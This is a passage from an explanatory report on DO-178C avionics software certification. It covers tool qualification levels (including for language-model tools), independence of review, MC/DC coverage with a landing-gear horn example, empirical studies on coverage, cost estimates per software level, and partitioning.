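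Qualification is necessary only when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Developers don't usually qualify compilers, for instance, because they test the executable code that the compiler produces. A separate document, DO-330, contains the requirements for qualification and divides them into five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on the software level and on the harm that the tool could do:

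| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and the developer also uses the result to justify reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It automates a check and could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

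Suppose a tool analyses source code for possible divisions by zero. If it only replaces the part of the code review that looks for them, it needs TQL-5. If the developer of Level A software also uses its results to justify running fewer robustness tests, it needs TQL-4, because the remaining checks are less likely to catch an error it misses. A code generator for the same software needs TQL-1 if nobody checks its output.

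At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool has to do in the project and shows that it does so in the environment where it will run. The developer doesn't need to know how the supplier built the tool. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's requirements and development. At TQL-1, the developer has to treat the tool much like Level A software, including MC/DC of its code.

Revision B divided tools into only two types, development and verification, and applied the same light requirements to all verification tools. EASA lets companies keep using their older qualification processes for verification tools that need only TQL-5, but they have to use DO-330 to requalify a tool that now needs TQL-4.

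These requirements are fairly lenient for tools that check. At Level A, a second person must confirm that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, but a tool qualified at TQL-5, the lightest level, could do this instead. This is presumably because other reviews and tests may still catch an error that a checking tool misses, whereas an error that a tool inserts may never be checked. Qualification at TQL-5 shows that the tool meets its stated requirements, but an error that falls outside them can still get through, so LDRA goes too far when it claims that proper qualification ensures that errors do not propagate.

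### AI tools and lighter guidance

DO-178C and DO-330 predate any language model that could write useful code, and neither has separate rules for tools based on machine learning. EASA's 2017 guidance doesn't mention such tools either. Since then, regulators have written mostly about machine learning inside aviation systems, the main subject of the FAA's July 2024 AI roadmap and of the AI trustworthiness proposals that EASA released for comment in November 2025. The ordinary rules on tools are the starting point for AI tools that developers use.

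Under those rules, a language model can write airborne code without being qualified, provided that the developer verifies the code in full. At Levels A and B, the sensible reading is that the engineer who prompted the model and accepted its output is the author, so another person has to do the independent reviews. If the same engineer could review the code because a machine wrote it, the separation between author and reviewer would mean very little.

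Using a model as the reviewer is harder to justify. For TQL-5, the developer has to state what the model must detect and show that it does so reliably. This is manageable for a coding standard, since the developer can list the rules and test each one. It is much harder when the model checks whether code complies with its low-level requirements, because any kind of mistake might be relevant and the model may answer differently from one run to the next. When a qualified tool or its environment changes, EASA also expects the applicant to analyse the effects and reverify or requalify the tool as necessary. A developer who relies on a supplier's online model may not know when it has changed.

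Putting code written by a language model into Level A software without checking it would mean qualifying the model at TQL-1, which would be difficult. At TQL-1, a tool needs requirements and a trace from them to its own code, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that don't trace to any requirement.

An applicant could also propose an alternative method and justify it with an assurance case, which DO-178C now lists as one way to do so. The FAA warns its engineers that they will generally need technical specialists to evaluate such a case.

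Regulators and standards bodies have also looked for lighter or more flexible routes for conventional software. Holloway and Graydon describe an FAA project to replace the long list of objectives with a minimal set of "overarching properties". Later versions had three: the developer has correctly captured what the system is for, the system does it, and anything else it does is harmless. Applicants could choose to argue for those properties directly. RTCA and EUROCAE also set up a joint committee, SC-240 and WG-117, whose work includes guidance for lower-risk applications and for commercial and open-source software. So far, the clearest relief for low-risk software within DO-178C is the shorter list of objectives at Level D.

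### Whether separate people make separate mistakes

Independence helps most if a second person tends to make different mistakes from the first. DO-248C says that independence helps but doesn't test the idea. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a closely related idea in an experiment published in 1986.

Knight and Leveson were studying multi-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares their outputs. Its reliability depends on whether the programs fail on different inputs. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

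Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been statistically independent, the chance of two or more programs failing on the same input would have been:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Multiplying the individual rates gives the two probabilities on the right. For example, P(none fails) is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇), where p₁ is the failure rate of the first program and so on. With the rates that Knight and Leveson measured, the formula predicts just under 130 shared failures in a million inputs. They found 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. They rejected the assumption of independence with more than 99% confidence.

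The students hadn't copied one another. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different students went wrong there, sometimes through different mistakes. Several of the difficulties involved geometry, such as comparing angles or handling three points on a straight line.

Supporters of multi-version programming objected that students had written the programs and that the experiment hadn't fully followed their recommended method for keeping versions different. The experiment also used a single problem with one specification, so the factor of ten is unlikely to hold elsewhere. But it directly tested the assumption that programs written separately fail independently, and the assumption did not hold. A second version can still be useful, since only one program failed on most of the inputs that caused any failure.

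Reviewing a program is a different task from writing another one, so the result applies only indirectly to DO-178C's separate verifiers. The same thing could easily happen in review, though, since a requirement that confuses the programmer may confuse the reviewer too. Suppose a program has 100 errors and an independent reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving 10. Now suppose 20 of the errors come from an ambiguous requirement that both people misread in the same way. The reviewer misses all 20 and catches 90% of the other 80, leaving 28. The reviewer still catches most of the errors, but almost three times as many remain as in the first case.

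Levels A and B require independent review of the requirements, which should remove some of these ambiguities before anyone writes code. Adding more reviewers with the same training and the same document would probably help less, since they might all miss the same ambiguities.

DO-178C allows a system to use several dissimilar versions of a program, the arrangement that Knight and Leveson studied, and discusses how to keep them independent. According to the FAA, the committee added a note in revision C saying that this discussion doesn't cover or intend any reduction of software levels. Any such reduction is a matter for the system safety assessment.

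## Structural coverage of the tests

A reviewer can confirm that every test is correct without noticing that one is missing. At Levels A to C, DO-178C therefore requires developers to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, the tests or the requirements behind them may be incomplete.

### Finding and resolving the gaps

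Testers write tests from the requirements and run them. They check that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs, and only then use a tool to find code that the tests didn't exercise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that running a line doesn't count as exercising it unless the test also compares the code's behaviour with the requirement it implements.

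The second check is necessary because two programmers can meet the same requirement with different code. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, a Boeing report for the FAA, uses the example of a program that takes three lengths and determines what kind of triangle they form, if any. One programmer might first check whether the lengths can form a triangle, and then work out the type. Another might work out the type first, which requires a separate validity check for each type. If the only invalid lengths in the tests are all different, such as 1, 2 and 4, they may be enough for the first program, but in the second they never reach the check that should reject 1, 1 and 3.

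DO-178C recognises four explanations for unexercised code, each with its own remedy. The examples are from the landing-gear horn.

| Explanation | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement covers the loss of sensor data, but no test cuts off the data | Writes the test from that requirement |
| Missing requirement | The programmer made the code reject negative heights and told nobody | Adds the requirement, then tests it |
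| Dead code | An old version of the horn logic is still in the program, but nothing calls it | Removes it and decides whether to retest |
| Deactivated code | Some code serves only an aircraft model with a different sensor | Shows that it can't run by accident, or tests it in the configuration that uses it |

When tests leave a line of code unexercised, Chilenski argues that testers should improve the way they derive tests from requirements, because that improves their understanding of how the system is supposed to behave. The quickest way to close the gap is to read the line and add a test that reaches it, but such a test only demonstrates what the code already does, and nobody learns why the line was there. In Chilenski's experience, the most common cause of a gap was an undocumented design or coding decision, and most of those decisions should have become derived requirements.

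Older guidance caused some of the confusion. DO-178A called for tests based on the code's structure, without specifying what kind or how many. DO-178B dropped that and kept structural coverage only as a measure of tests written from requirements. This is why Hayhurst and colleagues object even to the phrase "MC/DC testing".

### What developers measure at each level

A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no smaller one, such as "the height is below 500 feet". A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, made up of one condition, or several joined by operators such as "and" and "or".

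| Criterion | Levels | What the tests must do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | Run every statement at least once |
| Decision coverage | A, B | Make every decision come out both true and false, and use every entry and exit point |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | A | Do all of that, make every condition both true and false, and show that each condition affects its decision's outcome on its own |

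Levels A to C also require coverage of data coupling and control coupling. Data coupling is a component's dependence on data that it doesn't fully control, and control coupling is one component's influence over whether or how another runs. Suppose one component writes the aircraft's height in metres and the horn component reads it as feet. Separate tests of each component could run every statement and pass. The error appears only when a test runs both components and checks the data exchanged between them.

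At Level A, developers also have to look for compiler-added instructions that don't trace directly to any source statement. A common method is to compile a sample of every construct the project's coding standard allows and compare the machine instructions with the source. Developers then have to verify any added instructions separately, because full coverage of the source code doesn't show whether the tests exercised them.

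### A worked decision

Suppose the horn should sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet (A) and a leg of the landing gear is not locked down (B), or if a pilot presses a test button (C). The decision is (A and B) or C. In the tests below, TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

Three conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so exhaustive testing takes eight cases. Statement coverage needs only one that sounds the horn, such as TTF. Decision coverage needs two, for example TTF and FTF. MC/DC needs four:

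| Test | Situation | Correct result | Result if the code says "A or C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Low, a leg unlocked | Horn | Horn |
| FTF | High, a leg unlocked | Silence | Silence |
| TFF | Low, all legs locked | Silence | Horn |
| TFT | Low, all legs locked, button pressed | Horn | Horn |

Each condition has a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the result changes with it. TTF and FTF isolate A, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C.

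The program in the last column has a planted fault. It doesn't check the landing gear, so the horn sounds on every approach below 500 feet. Tests TTF and FTF give full decision coverage of the intended decision, and the faulty program passes both. It fails TFF, where the gear is locked and the horn should be silent.

MC/DC usually requires one more test for each added condition, while the number of combinations doubles. A decision with ten conditions needs 11 tests for MC/DC and 1,024 for exhaustive testing.

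Chilenski also worked out how much protection a given number of tests provides. With N conditions there are 2^N combinations, and a program could answer true or false to each, so there are 2^(2^N) possible functions. After M different tests, 2^(2^N − M) of these functions still fit all the results, and only one of them is correct. He puts the chance of detecting a wrong function at:

P = 1 − (2^(2^N − M) − 1) / 2^(2^N)

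For the horn, N is 3 and there are 256 possible functions:

| Criterion | Tests | Wrong functions that still fit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 1 | 127 | 50% |
| Decision coverage | 2 | 63 | 75% |
| MC/DC | 4 | 15 | 94% |
| Every combination | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The formula treats all wrong functions as equally likely, although a programmer is more likely to drop a condition or confuse "and" with "or" than to write a function at random. It also depends only on the number of tests, so any four different tests of the horn would score 94%. The formula therefore can't justify MC/DC's particular choice of tests.

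MC/DC has more than one form. The strict form, unique-cause MC/DC, allows only one condition to change within a pair. Tests can't fully satisfy it for a decision such as (A and B) or (A and C), because the two A's always change together. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change as long as they don't affect the outcome. In the horn decision, FTF and TFT would isolate C, since "A and B" is false in both. Revision C's definition of MC/DC allows masking.

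Some developers measure coverage on the compiled program instead of the source. They long assumed that tests that took every machine branch both ways achieved MC/DC, provided that the program stopped evaluating a decision once the result was determined. The horn decision is a counterexample. The tests TTF, TFT and FTF take every branch both ways, but no two of them isolate B, and code with the "A or C" fault passes all three.

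### Faults that full coverage can miss

The planted fault is harder to catch than the table suggests, because a coverage tool measures the code as written, and the faulty code contains only A and C. The tests TTF, FTF and FTT achieve full MC/DC of "A or C", and the program gives the correct answer in all three because a leg is unlocked each time. Full coverage therefore doesn't require a test with the legs locked. A tester who reads the requirement has reason to add one, since the horn is supposed to depend on the landing gear.

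MC/DC gives more protection when the condition is in the code but the programmer has used it wrongly. If the programmer had written (A or B) or C, isolating A would require a test with A true and both B and C false, and the horn would sound when it should be silent.

MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in a condition, because it considers only whether a condition such as "the height is below 500 feet" is true or false. If the programmer typed 50 instead of 500, tests at 20 feet and 2,000 feet would make the condition true and false respectively, and both would pass. Requirements-based tests just below, at and just above 500 feet would catch the mistake. Chilenski proposed extending MC/DC to comparisons of this kind, but the Level A objective doesn't include the extension.

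Some faults come from missing requirements. Suppose the horn should also sound at any height if the flaps are fully extended for landing and a leg is unlocked, but nobody included this in the requirements. The programmer didn't write a condition for the flaps, and the testers had no reason to move them. The program passes the tests for all eight combinations of A, B and C. No coverage criterion can find this fault, because the code has no flap condition to cover.

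### Experiments on coverage and fault detection

Chilenski's study mainly compared the forms of MC/DC. He took 20,256 logical expressions from the Ada source code of five Level A systems, all from one supplier. About 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC and decision coverage are the same. Nearly all expressions with up to six conditions needed one more test than they had conditions, whichever form he used.

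He also generated artificial expressions and planted faults in them. For expressions with two to four conditions, the smallest test sets that satisfied MC/DC detected about 94% to 95% of the faults, with almost no difference between the strict and masking forms. He recommended masking because it gives testers more ways to meet the criterion. But he had no real faults from airborne software, and he couldn't say whether tests chosen for MC/DC would do better than the same number chosen at random.

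In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) studied real faults in the attitude control software of a small scientific satellite, about 6,000 lines of C. They first wrote tests from the specification and ran them in a simulator, then measured coverage and added tests until they reached MC/DC.

Most of the unexercised code dealt with errors, such as failed sensors, a clock that jumped backwards or an impossible voltage. Some of these checks weren't in the specification, so nobody could have derived tests for them from it. One unexercised function limited the magnetic steering commands, but another part of the program already did this, so the function wasn't needed.

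The most telling fault involved the satellite's four solar paddles, whose state an early version of the program stored as 1 for deployed and 0 for stowed. The developers later switched to a separate bit for each paddle, but some of the code still checked for the value 1, which no longer meant that all four were deployed. The program therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to rotation. These were close enough to the right figures that the simulator tests looked normal, and the fault was found only because those tests couldn't make the check for 1 true.

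Most of the added tests showed that the software was correct, but a few exposed further errors. In one case, a bad magnetometer reading made the program use an uninitialized pointer and crash. In another, a fault in one sun sensor made the program discard data from every sun sensor, which was reasonable for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure.

Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a less strict criterion than MC/DC would not have been enough. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for measuring coverage at all. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. One problem could be found only with MC/DC, but it was harmless, and decision coverage would also have found the paddle fault. They argued that this was luck, because decision coverage would have missed a similar fault with a different operator. They also didn't test whether spending the same time on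 more tests from the specification would have found as much.

Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes were more sceptical of coverage in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They made 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from each program's existing tests. They measured how well each suite detected faults by running it on mutants, copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each. Larger suites had higher coverage and detected more mutants. Among suites of the same size, however, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate, and stricter coverage criteria predicted detection no better than statement coverage did.

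In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues used seven systems to compare test suites that tools had generated to satisfy a coverage criterion with random suites of the same size. The random suites often found as many faults, and sometimes more. Coverage was more useful as a supplement, because when they started from random tests and kept a subset that still achieved coverage, the subset found up to 13.5% more faults than tests generated specifically for coverage.

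These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used coverage for different purposes. Dupuy and Leveson investigated each gap in coverage, which led them to faults and to omissions in the specification. Inozemtseva and Holmes used the coverage percentage to predict fault detection and did not investigate the gaps, though they too thought coverage useful for finding undertested parts of a program. The importance of suite size in their results also fits Chilenski's formula, in which the result depends only on the number of tests.

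The Java programs weren't avionics, and mutants may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. The satellite study examined only one program. So the evidence for investigating gaps is encouraging but limited, and there is little reason to trust a high coverage figure when nobody knows how the developer reached it.

### How developers can game the measure

A developer can make MC/DC easier to achieve by splitting a decision without changing what the program does. The horn decision could become two lines, where X is a new variable:

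X = A and B

horn = X or C

The tests TTF, TFT and FTF now achieve full MC/DC. They are the same three that took every machine branch both ways. TTF and TFT count as isolating B, because changing B changes X. But in TFT a pilot is pressing the test button, so the horn sounds whatever X is. If the programmer forgets B in the first line, the program still passes all three tests.

In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) measured this on four real avionics systems. They made two versions of each system, one with complex decisions and one with those decisions split into simple steps, and generated tests to achieve MC/DC on each. The complex versions needed 125% to 1,567% more tests. When run on the complex versions, the tests for the split versions achieved only 13% to 68% coverage and found 18% to 99% fewer faults than the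 tests made for the complex versions.

A tool generated these tests to achieve coverage, so the effect is probably smaller when people write tests from requirements before anyone measures coverage. But splitting expressions would still hide gaps that the measure ought to report, even if nobody intended it to. Programmers split long expressions to make them easier to read, and the modelling tools that the researchers describe measured MC/DC one logical operator at a time, which has the same effect.

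Gay and colleagues recommend measuring coverage on a version with the decisions put back together. Another remedy is a stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, which requires a condition's effect to reach an output that the test checks. TFT would then no longer help to isolate B, since the horn sounds either way. In Gay and colleagues' 2015 experiments, tests generated for this criterion could detect more faults than random suites of equal size.

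Generating tests from the code is a more direct way to cheat. Given the faulty decision "A or C", a tool could produce TTF, FTF and FTT, report full MC/DC, and never test a landing with the gear locked. If the tool also runs the program to obtain the expected results, even adding TFF would not reveal the fault. The tool would record as correct that the horn sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear locked, and the test would pass from then on. The same can happen when a tester reads the code to work out what a test should expect. The programmer's misunderstanding then enters the test, even if the tester is a different person, as DO-178C's rules on independence intend.

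Tools can generate tests from requirements rather than from code. Sun, Brain and colleagues (2017) developed one such method in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*. Engineers first translate low-level requirements into precise logical statements about a function's inputs and outputs. The method then applies MC/DC to those statements and adds cases at the boundaries. For a requirement that M is at least 0 and N is at most 1,000, MC/DC alone gives three cases, and the boundary cases bring the total to eight. A program called a model checker then finds input values that fit each case.

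Because these tests come from the requirements, the developer can still measure how much of the code they cover and learn from the gaps. But if engineers leave a condition out of the requirements, the generated tests will leave it out too.

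## What each step up costs

Published estimates of how much work each level takes differ widely. A line of Level A code takes about six times as much work as a line of Level D code by one set of figures, and about one and a half times as much by another. Both sets come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer, and neither includes enough project data for an outsider to check it.

### Lines of code per day

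One way to measure the effort at each level is to count the lines of source code a project produces per person per day. The counts are low because they also include the time spent on requirements, reviews, tests and records. One set of ranges is 3 to 12 lines at Level A, 8 to 20 at Level B, 15 to 40 at Level C and 25 to 64 at Level D.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in embedded software, published these ranges in a 2018 blog post, *Cost of highly safety critical software*. He took them from a report on the website of Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe. Eurocontrol doesn't seem to have written the report, and *Functional Safety*, a cost guide from the Swiss engineering firm Solcept, attributes it to Rockwell Collins, an American avionics manufacturer. The report covers the cost of certifying future aircraft radios under DO-178B, and its file name suggests it dates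 from January 2009.

The method behind the ranges is unclear. Koopman says the report labels them "industry experience" and also contains less pessimistic cost models. Solcept could not trace the source of the report's "industry averages". One of the other models, as Solcept cites it, adds 54% from Level D to Level C and another 43% from Level C to Level B, so Level B costs 2.2 times as much as Level D. Using the midpoints of the daily ranges, it costs 3.2 times as much.

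Rockwell Collins knew these costs firsthand, but it also had reason to emphasize them. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that the company's certification costs had exceeded its product development costs for the first time.

Solcept gives 125 to 500 hours per thousand lines at Levels C and D, and 400 to 2,500 at Levels A and B. These figures match the ranges for lines per day, converted at eight hours a day, so they are not a second estimate. At 64 lines a day, for example, a thousand lines take 125 hours.

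A completed project provides a better check. Between 2013 and 2017 a Brazilian company developed about 170,000 lines of Level A fly-by-wire software in 270,560 hours. That is about five lines per eight-hour day, well inside the range for Level A. The figure is rough because a code generator wrote some of the lines, and it is unclear whether the hours include those of an American supplier that wrote the low-level software.

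The company had estimated the effort in advance with COCOMO II, a general formula for software projects. With the company's settings for factors such as required reliability and the team's experience, the formula was:

Person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.1107 × 1.767

For an expected 140,000 lines, the formula gave 1,257 person-months. The work took 1,780, an overrun of about 40%, and the schedule grew from 31 months to 54. More than half of the error in effort came from underestimating the line count. Entering the final 170,000 lines raises the estimate to about 1,560 person-months and cuts the overrun to 14%. The formula also put the largest team on coding, but verification needed the most people, 55 at its peak.

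### Hilderman's smaller steps

The consultant Vance Hilderman, in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, calls it a myth that costs rise most between Levels B and A. His firm lists the increases level by level in AFuzion's *UAV’s*, a paper on software for drones:

| Level | Increase over the level below | Cost relative to Level E |
|---|---|---|
| E | Baseline | 1.00 |
| D | 15% | 1.15 |
| C | 35% | 1.55 |
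| B | 10% | 1.71 |
| A | 5% | 1.79 |

On these figures, Level A software costs only 56% more than Level D software. The largest increase is from D to C, where statement coverage and testing of the low-level requirements begin.

Hilderman says the step from Level C to Level B is small because Level C already requires tests of detailed low-level requirements. He says those tests usually cover 80% to 90% or more of the branches in the code, which leaves less work to reach the decision coverage that Level B adds. He also thinks good companies already have independent reviews and tight control of their records. For Level A, he argues that most of the extra reliability has to come from redundant hardware, whose cost he leaves out.

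Hilderman bases his figures on dozens of "gap analyses", two-to-four-week studies in which a consultant compares a company's existing process with DO-178C. AFuzion cites more than 20 drone projects for its table. The firm sells gap analyses and training, so it benefits if clients believe certification is affordable with the right help. Hilderman has probably seen more certification projects than most of his critics, but a gap analysis estimates the work a company has left and doesn't record what it eventually spent.

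His paper is also inconsistent, because he writes that DO-178C raises initial software engineering costs by 25% to 40%, a range that fits none of the levels in the table.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap probably comes from comparing different programs. Level A code includes flight controls, which have to meet tight timing deadlines and handle failed sensors, and such code would be slow to write at any level. Solcept says that a project's place within its range depends mainly on complexity, and that signal processing can exceed the top of it. The daily rates therefore probably overstate the added cost of developing the same program at Level A instead of Level D, which is what Hilderman's percentages are supposed to measure.

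Hilderman's percentages probably understate the cost of moving from Level D to Level C, because his Level D project does more than it has to. He describes Level D software as generally having low-level requirements, but DO-178C no longer requires them at that level. If a company already does much of the Level C work on its Level D projects, moving up will look cheap.

Cost estimates also start from different baselines. Hilderman's is medium-quality financial or consumer software from a company rated between 2 and 3 on CMMI, a five-point scale of how well an organisation defines and controls its processes. Solcept's is a product that works under normal conditions and has little documentation. Solcept puts Level E at three times that baseline, Levels C and D at five times, and Levels A and B at seven times. Measured against Level E instead, Solcept's Level A costs 2.3 times as much, which isn't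 far from Hilderman's 1.8. But Solcept used Hilderman's figures to produce its own, so the two estimates aren't independent.

Solcept's guide contains figures that support both sides of the disagreement. Its multiples put the cost of Levels A and B at 1.4 times that of C and D, while its hours per thousand lines put it at about four times, using the geometric mean of each range.

A team's experience can affect cost as much as the level does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Estimating the Effort and Cost of a DO-254 Program*, which covers the equivalent standard for hardware, says that highly experienced teams can be several times more productive than teams with little or no experience. Hilderman also warns that certification is never cheap on a first project.

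The way a company organises the work also affects how much effort it takes. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compared two similar aerospace projects. One used Scrum, a method of working in short repeated cycles, adapted to meet the Level A objectives. The other completed each phase before starting the next. The Scrum project needed 76% less effort per requirement. Because the study covered only two projects, differences between the teams or the tasks could explain part of the gap.

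Redundant hardware explains less of the disagreement than Hilderman's emphasis on it suggests. It makes a Level A product more expensive, but lines per day measure software work, so both sets of figures appear to exclude the cost of hardware.

### What developers said about the cost

Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, surveyed American aviation software developers for NASA and the FAA. The team included Knight and Leveson, whose experiment on separately written programs came 13 years earlier. It received 292 usable responses, most of them from employees of equipment suppliers. These are opinions about DO-178B, not accounts, but they show which requirements people found expensive:

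| Requirement | Cost negligible or small | Cost substantial |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 17% | 67.5% |
| Independence | 43.5% | 47% |
| Tool qualification | 60% | 36% |
| Quality assurance | 58% | 32% |

Another 7% called the cost of MC/DC nearly prohibitive. Only people with Level A experience answered that question, and several said tools had reduced the cost.

The answers on MC/DC are hard to reconcile with Hilderman's figure of 5% for the step from B to A, but they don't refute it. On a $5 million project, 5% is $250,000, which an engineer might well call substantial. Coverage tools may also have improved since 1999.

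Hayhurst and colleagues also asked what companies would do if the requirements disappeared. 58.5% of respondents said their company would spend as much as now, or almost as much, on independence. Companies would apparently pay for much of the independent checking anyway, so whether it counts as a cost of the level depends on the baseline. Most of the spending on MC/DC comes from the requirement, since 71% said their company would spend substantially less on it or nothing.

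### A budget for 50,000 lines

The table applies both sets of figures to a program of 50,000 lines. The last column starts from the same Level D cost as the column before it and adds Hilderman's percentages.

| Level | Person-days, full range | Person-days at the mid-range rate | Person-days by Hilderman's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,200–16,700 | 6,700 | 1,750 |
| B | 2,500–6,250 | 3,600 | 1,670 |
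| C | 1,250–3,300 | 1,800 | 1,520 |
| D | 800–2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

At 220 working days a year, the mid-range figures come to about 30 person-years at Level A and five at Level D. The ranges overlap, so an efficient Level A team can use less effort than an inefficient Level B team.

At $50 an hour, the rate Solcept uses for its conversions, the Level A range is about $1.7 million to $6.7 million. Solcept also quotes Coverity, a vendor of code analysis tools, which put typical certification costs at $25 to $100 per line without separating the levels. For this program, that would be $1.25 million to $5 million.

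### Splitting the program

A developer can save money by keeping the critical part small. Suppose that only 5,000 of the 50,000 lines move a control surface, and that the rest record data for the mechanics. If the control software is Level A and the recording software is Level D, the mid-range rates give:

5,000 ÷ 7.5 + 45,000 ÷ 44.5 = 667 + 1,011 = about 1,700 person-days

The whole program at Level A would take 6,700. Hilderman's steps give a smaller saving, from about 1,750 days to 1,190.

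If the two parts share a computer, the developer has to show that they are properly partitioned. DO-178C sets these conditions:

- The recording software must not be able to alter the control software's code, stored data, inputs or outputs.
- It may use the shared processor only during its scheduled time, so that an endless loop in the recorder can't delay a control command.
- A failure of hardware that only one part uses must not harm the other part.
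- The software that enforces the separation must itself be at least at the level of the most critical part, which here is Level A. The safety assessment has to cover any hardware that helps to enforce it.

A developer might test the separation by making the recording software write to a forbidden address or refuse to stop.

Even perfect partitioning doesn't prove that the recording software belongs at Level D. If the control software uses an airspeed that the recording software calculates, a wrong airspeed can pass through a permitted channel and move the control surface. The safety assessment therefore has to show that no output of the Level D part, however wrong, can contribute to anything worse than a minor failure condition.

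If the developer has to write another 3,000 lines at Level A to enforce the separation, that adds 400 days at the mid-range rate. The total is then about 2,100 days, still less than a third of the time needed to do everything at Level A. Under Hilderman's steps, the extra lines add only about 105 days, but the saving before counting them was also smaller.

The 667 days for the control software may be too low. Solcept warns that its multiples are too optimistic for projects with only a little safety-related functionality, because documents, processes and protection against hardware faults take up a larger share of the work. In the 1999 survey, developers most commonly answered that the FAA's written guidance was insufficient on a group of special topics that included partitioning.

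### Why counting objectives understates the cost

Based on the daily rates, Level A takes 5.3 times as much time per line as Level D when comparing the fastest rates for each level, and 8.3 times as much when comparing the slowest. Level A has only 2.7 times as many objectives as Level D.

Much of the difference comes from objectives whose cost depends on the size of the program. Half of the objectives at Level D concern how the project is run, and a plan for 50,000 lines of code needn't be ten times as long as one for 5,000. But the work of reviewing and testing grows with every requirement and line. The ratio for verification objectives alone is 4.8, which is closer to the cost ratio but still omits the extra independent checking at Level A.

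Hilderman's cost increases for the top two levels happen to be close to the increases in the number of objectives. Level B has 11% more objectives than Level C, and he puts its cost 10% higher. Level A has 3% more objectives than Level B, and he puts its cost 5% higher. The match isn't reassuring, because some objectives take much more work than others.

### The incentive to classify low

A company has a reason to argue for a cheaper level when one is available. Suppose engineers can't decide whether a failure of the 50,000-line program would be major (Level C) or hazardous (Level B). The developer could start at Level C and accept the risk that the level will rise later.

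A late rise can be expensive. Solcept estimates that making existing software safe takes almost as much effort as developing it, because the safety requirements usually force a thorough restructuring. Software that already meets Level C should need less rework than that, but assume the worst case, in which the developer has to start again. With p as the probability that the level will rise, the expected cost of starting low is:

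1,818 + p × 3,571 person-days

Starting at Level B takes 3,571 days. On these figures, starting at Level C takes fewer days on average whenever p is below 49%. If some of the Level C work can be reused, this holds at even higher probabilities. With Hilderman's smaller step, starting at Level C takes fewer days only when p is below 9%, and the developer might as well choose the higher level to be safe.

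The calculation leaves out the cost of delaying the aircraft, which gives manufacturers a reason to be more careful. It also leaves out the harm, mostly to the people aboard, that would result if the level is too low and nobody notices.

A higher classification can affect more than the software. For MCAS, it would have ruled out Boeing's single-sensor design.

There is some evidence that companies respond to these incentives. Hilderman says that developers moved functions from software into hardware to avoid certification under DO-178B, which didn't apply to hardware. Programmable chips made this easier, since they can carry out logic as complicated as a program's. Regulators now apply DO-254, the hardware standard, to such devices. Hilderman doesn't say how common the practice was.

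At workshops before the 1999 survey, participants also alleged that companies shopped around among FAA offices for favourable treatment. The survey didn't support this. Respondents who had used several offices mostly said they did so because their customers were in different regions, although companies that did shop around might not have admitted it.

Figures on disputes over the level itself are scarce, but the survey shows that disagreements with the authority can be expensive. Of 52 respondents who had worked with more than one FAA office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance or demands within three years, and most of those 39 said this had caused major additional costs. Half of the respondents who knew their main office well said it had gone back on a verbal agreement, which they most often attributed to a change of FAA staff.

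Respondents also complained about late changes to documents. About 55% had had to update documents near the end of a project even though the changes did not affect safety or maintenance, and most of these updates delayed approval. Changing the software level late would require far more new evidence, so settling it at the planning review takes the least work.

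## Whether higher levels give safer software

Nobody has convincingly measured how much safer Level A makes a program, which makes its extra cost harder to judge. Serious failures of airborne software are too rare to count in a test, and those that happen in service usually have several causes. The available evidence is a good safety record, one disputed comparison of Level A with Level B, and attempts to work out the reasoning behind the levels.

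### Why testing can't settle it

Suppose a developer wants to show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, the rate that regulators set for catastrophic failure conditions. If the program fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For 99% confidence, the test has to be so long that a program failing at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would get through it only 1% of the time:

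e^(−10⁻⁹ × t) = 0.01, so t = 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

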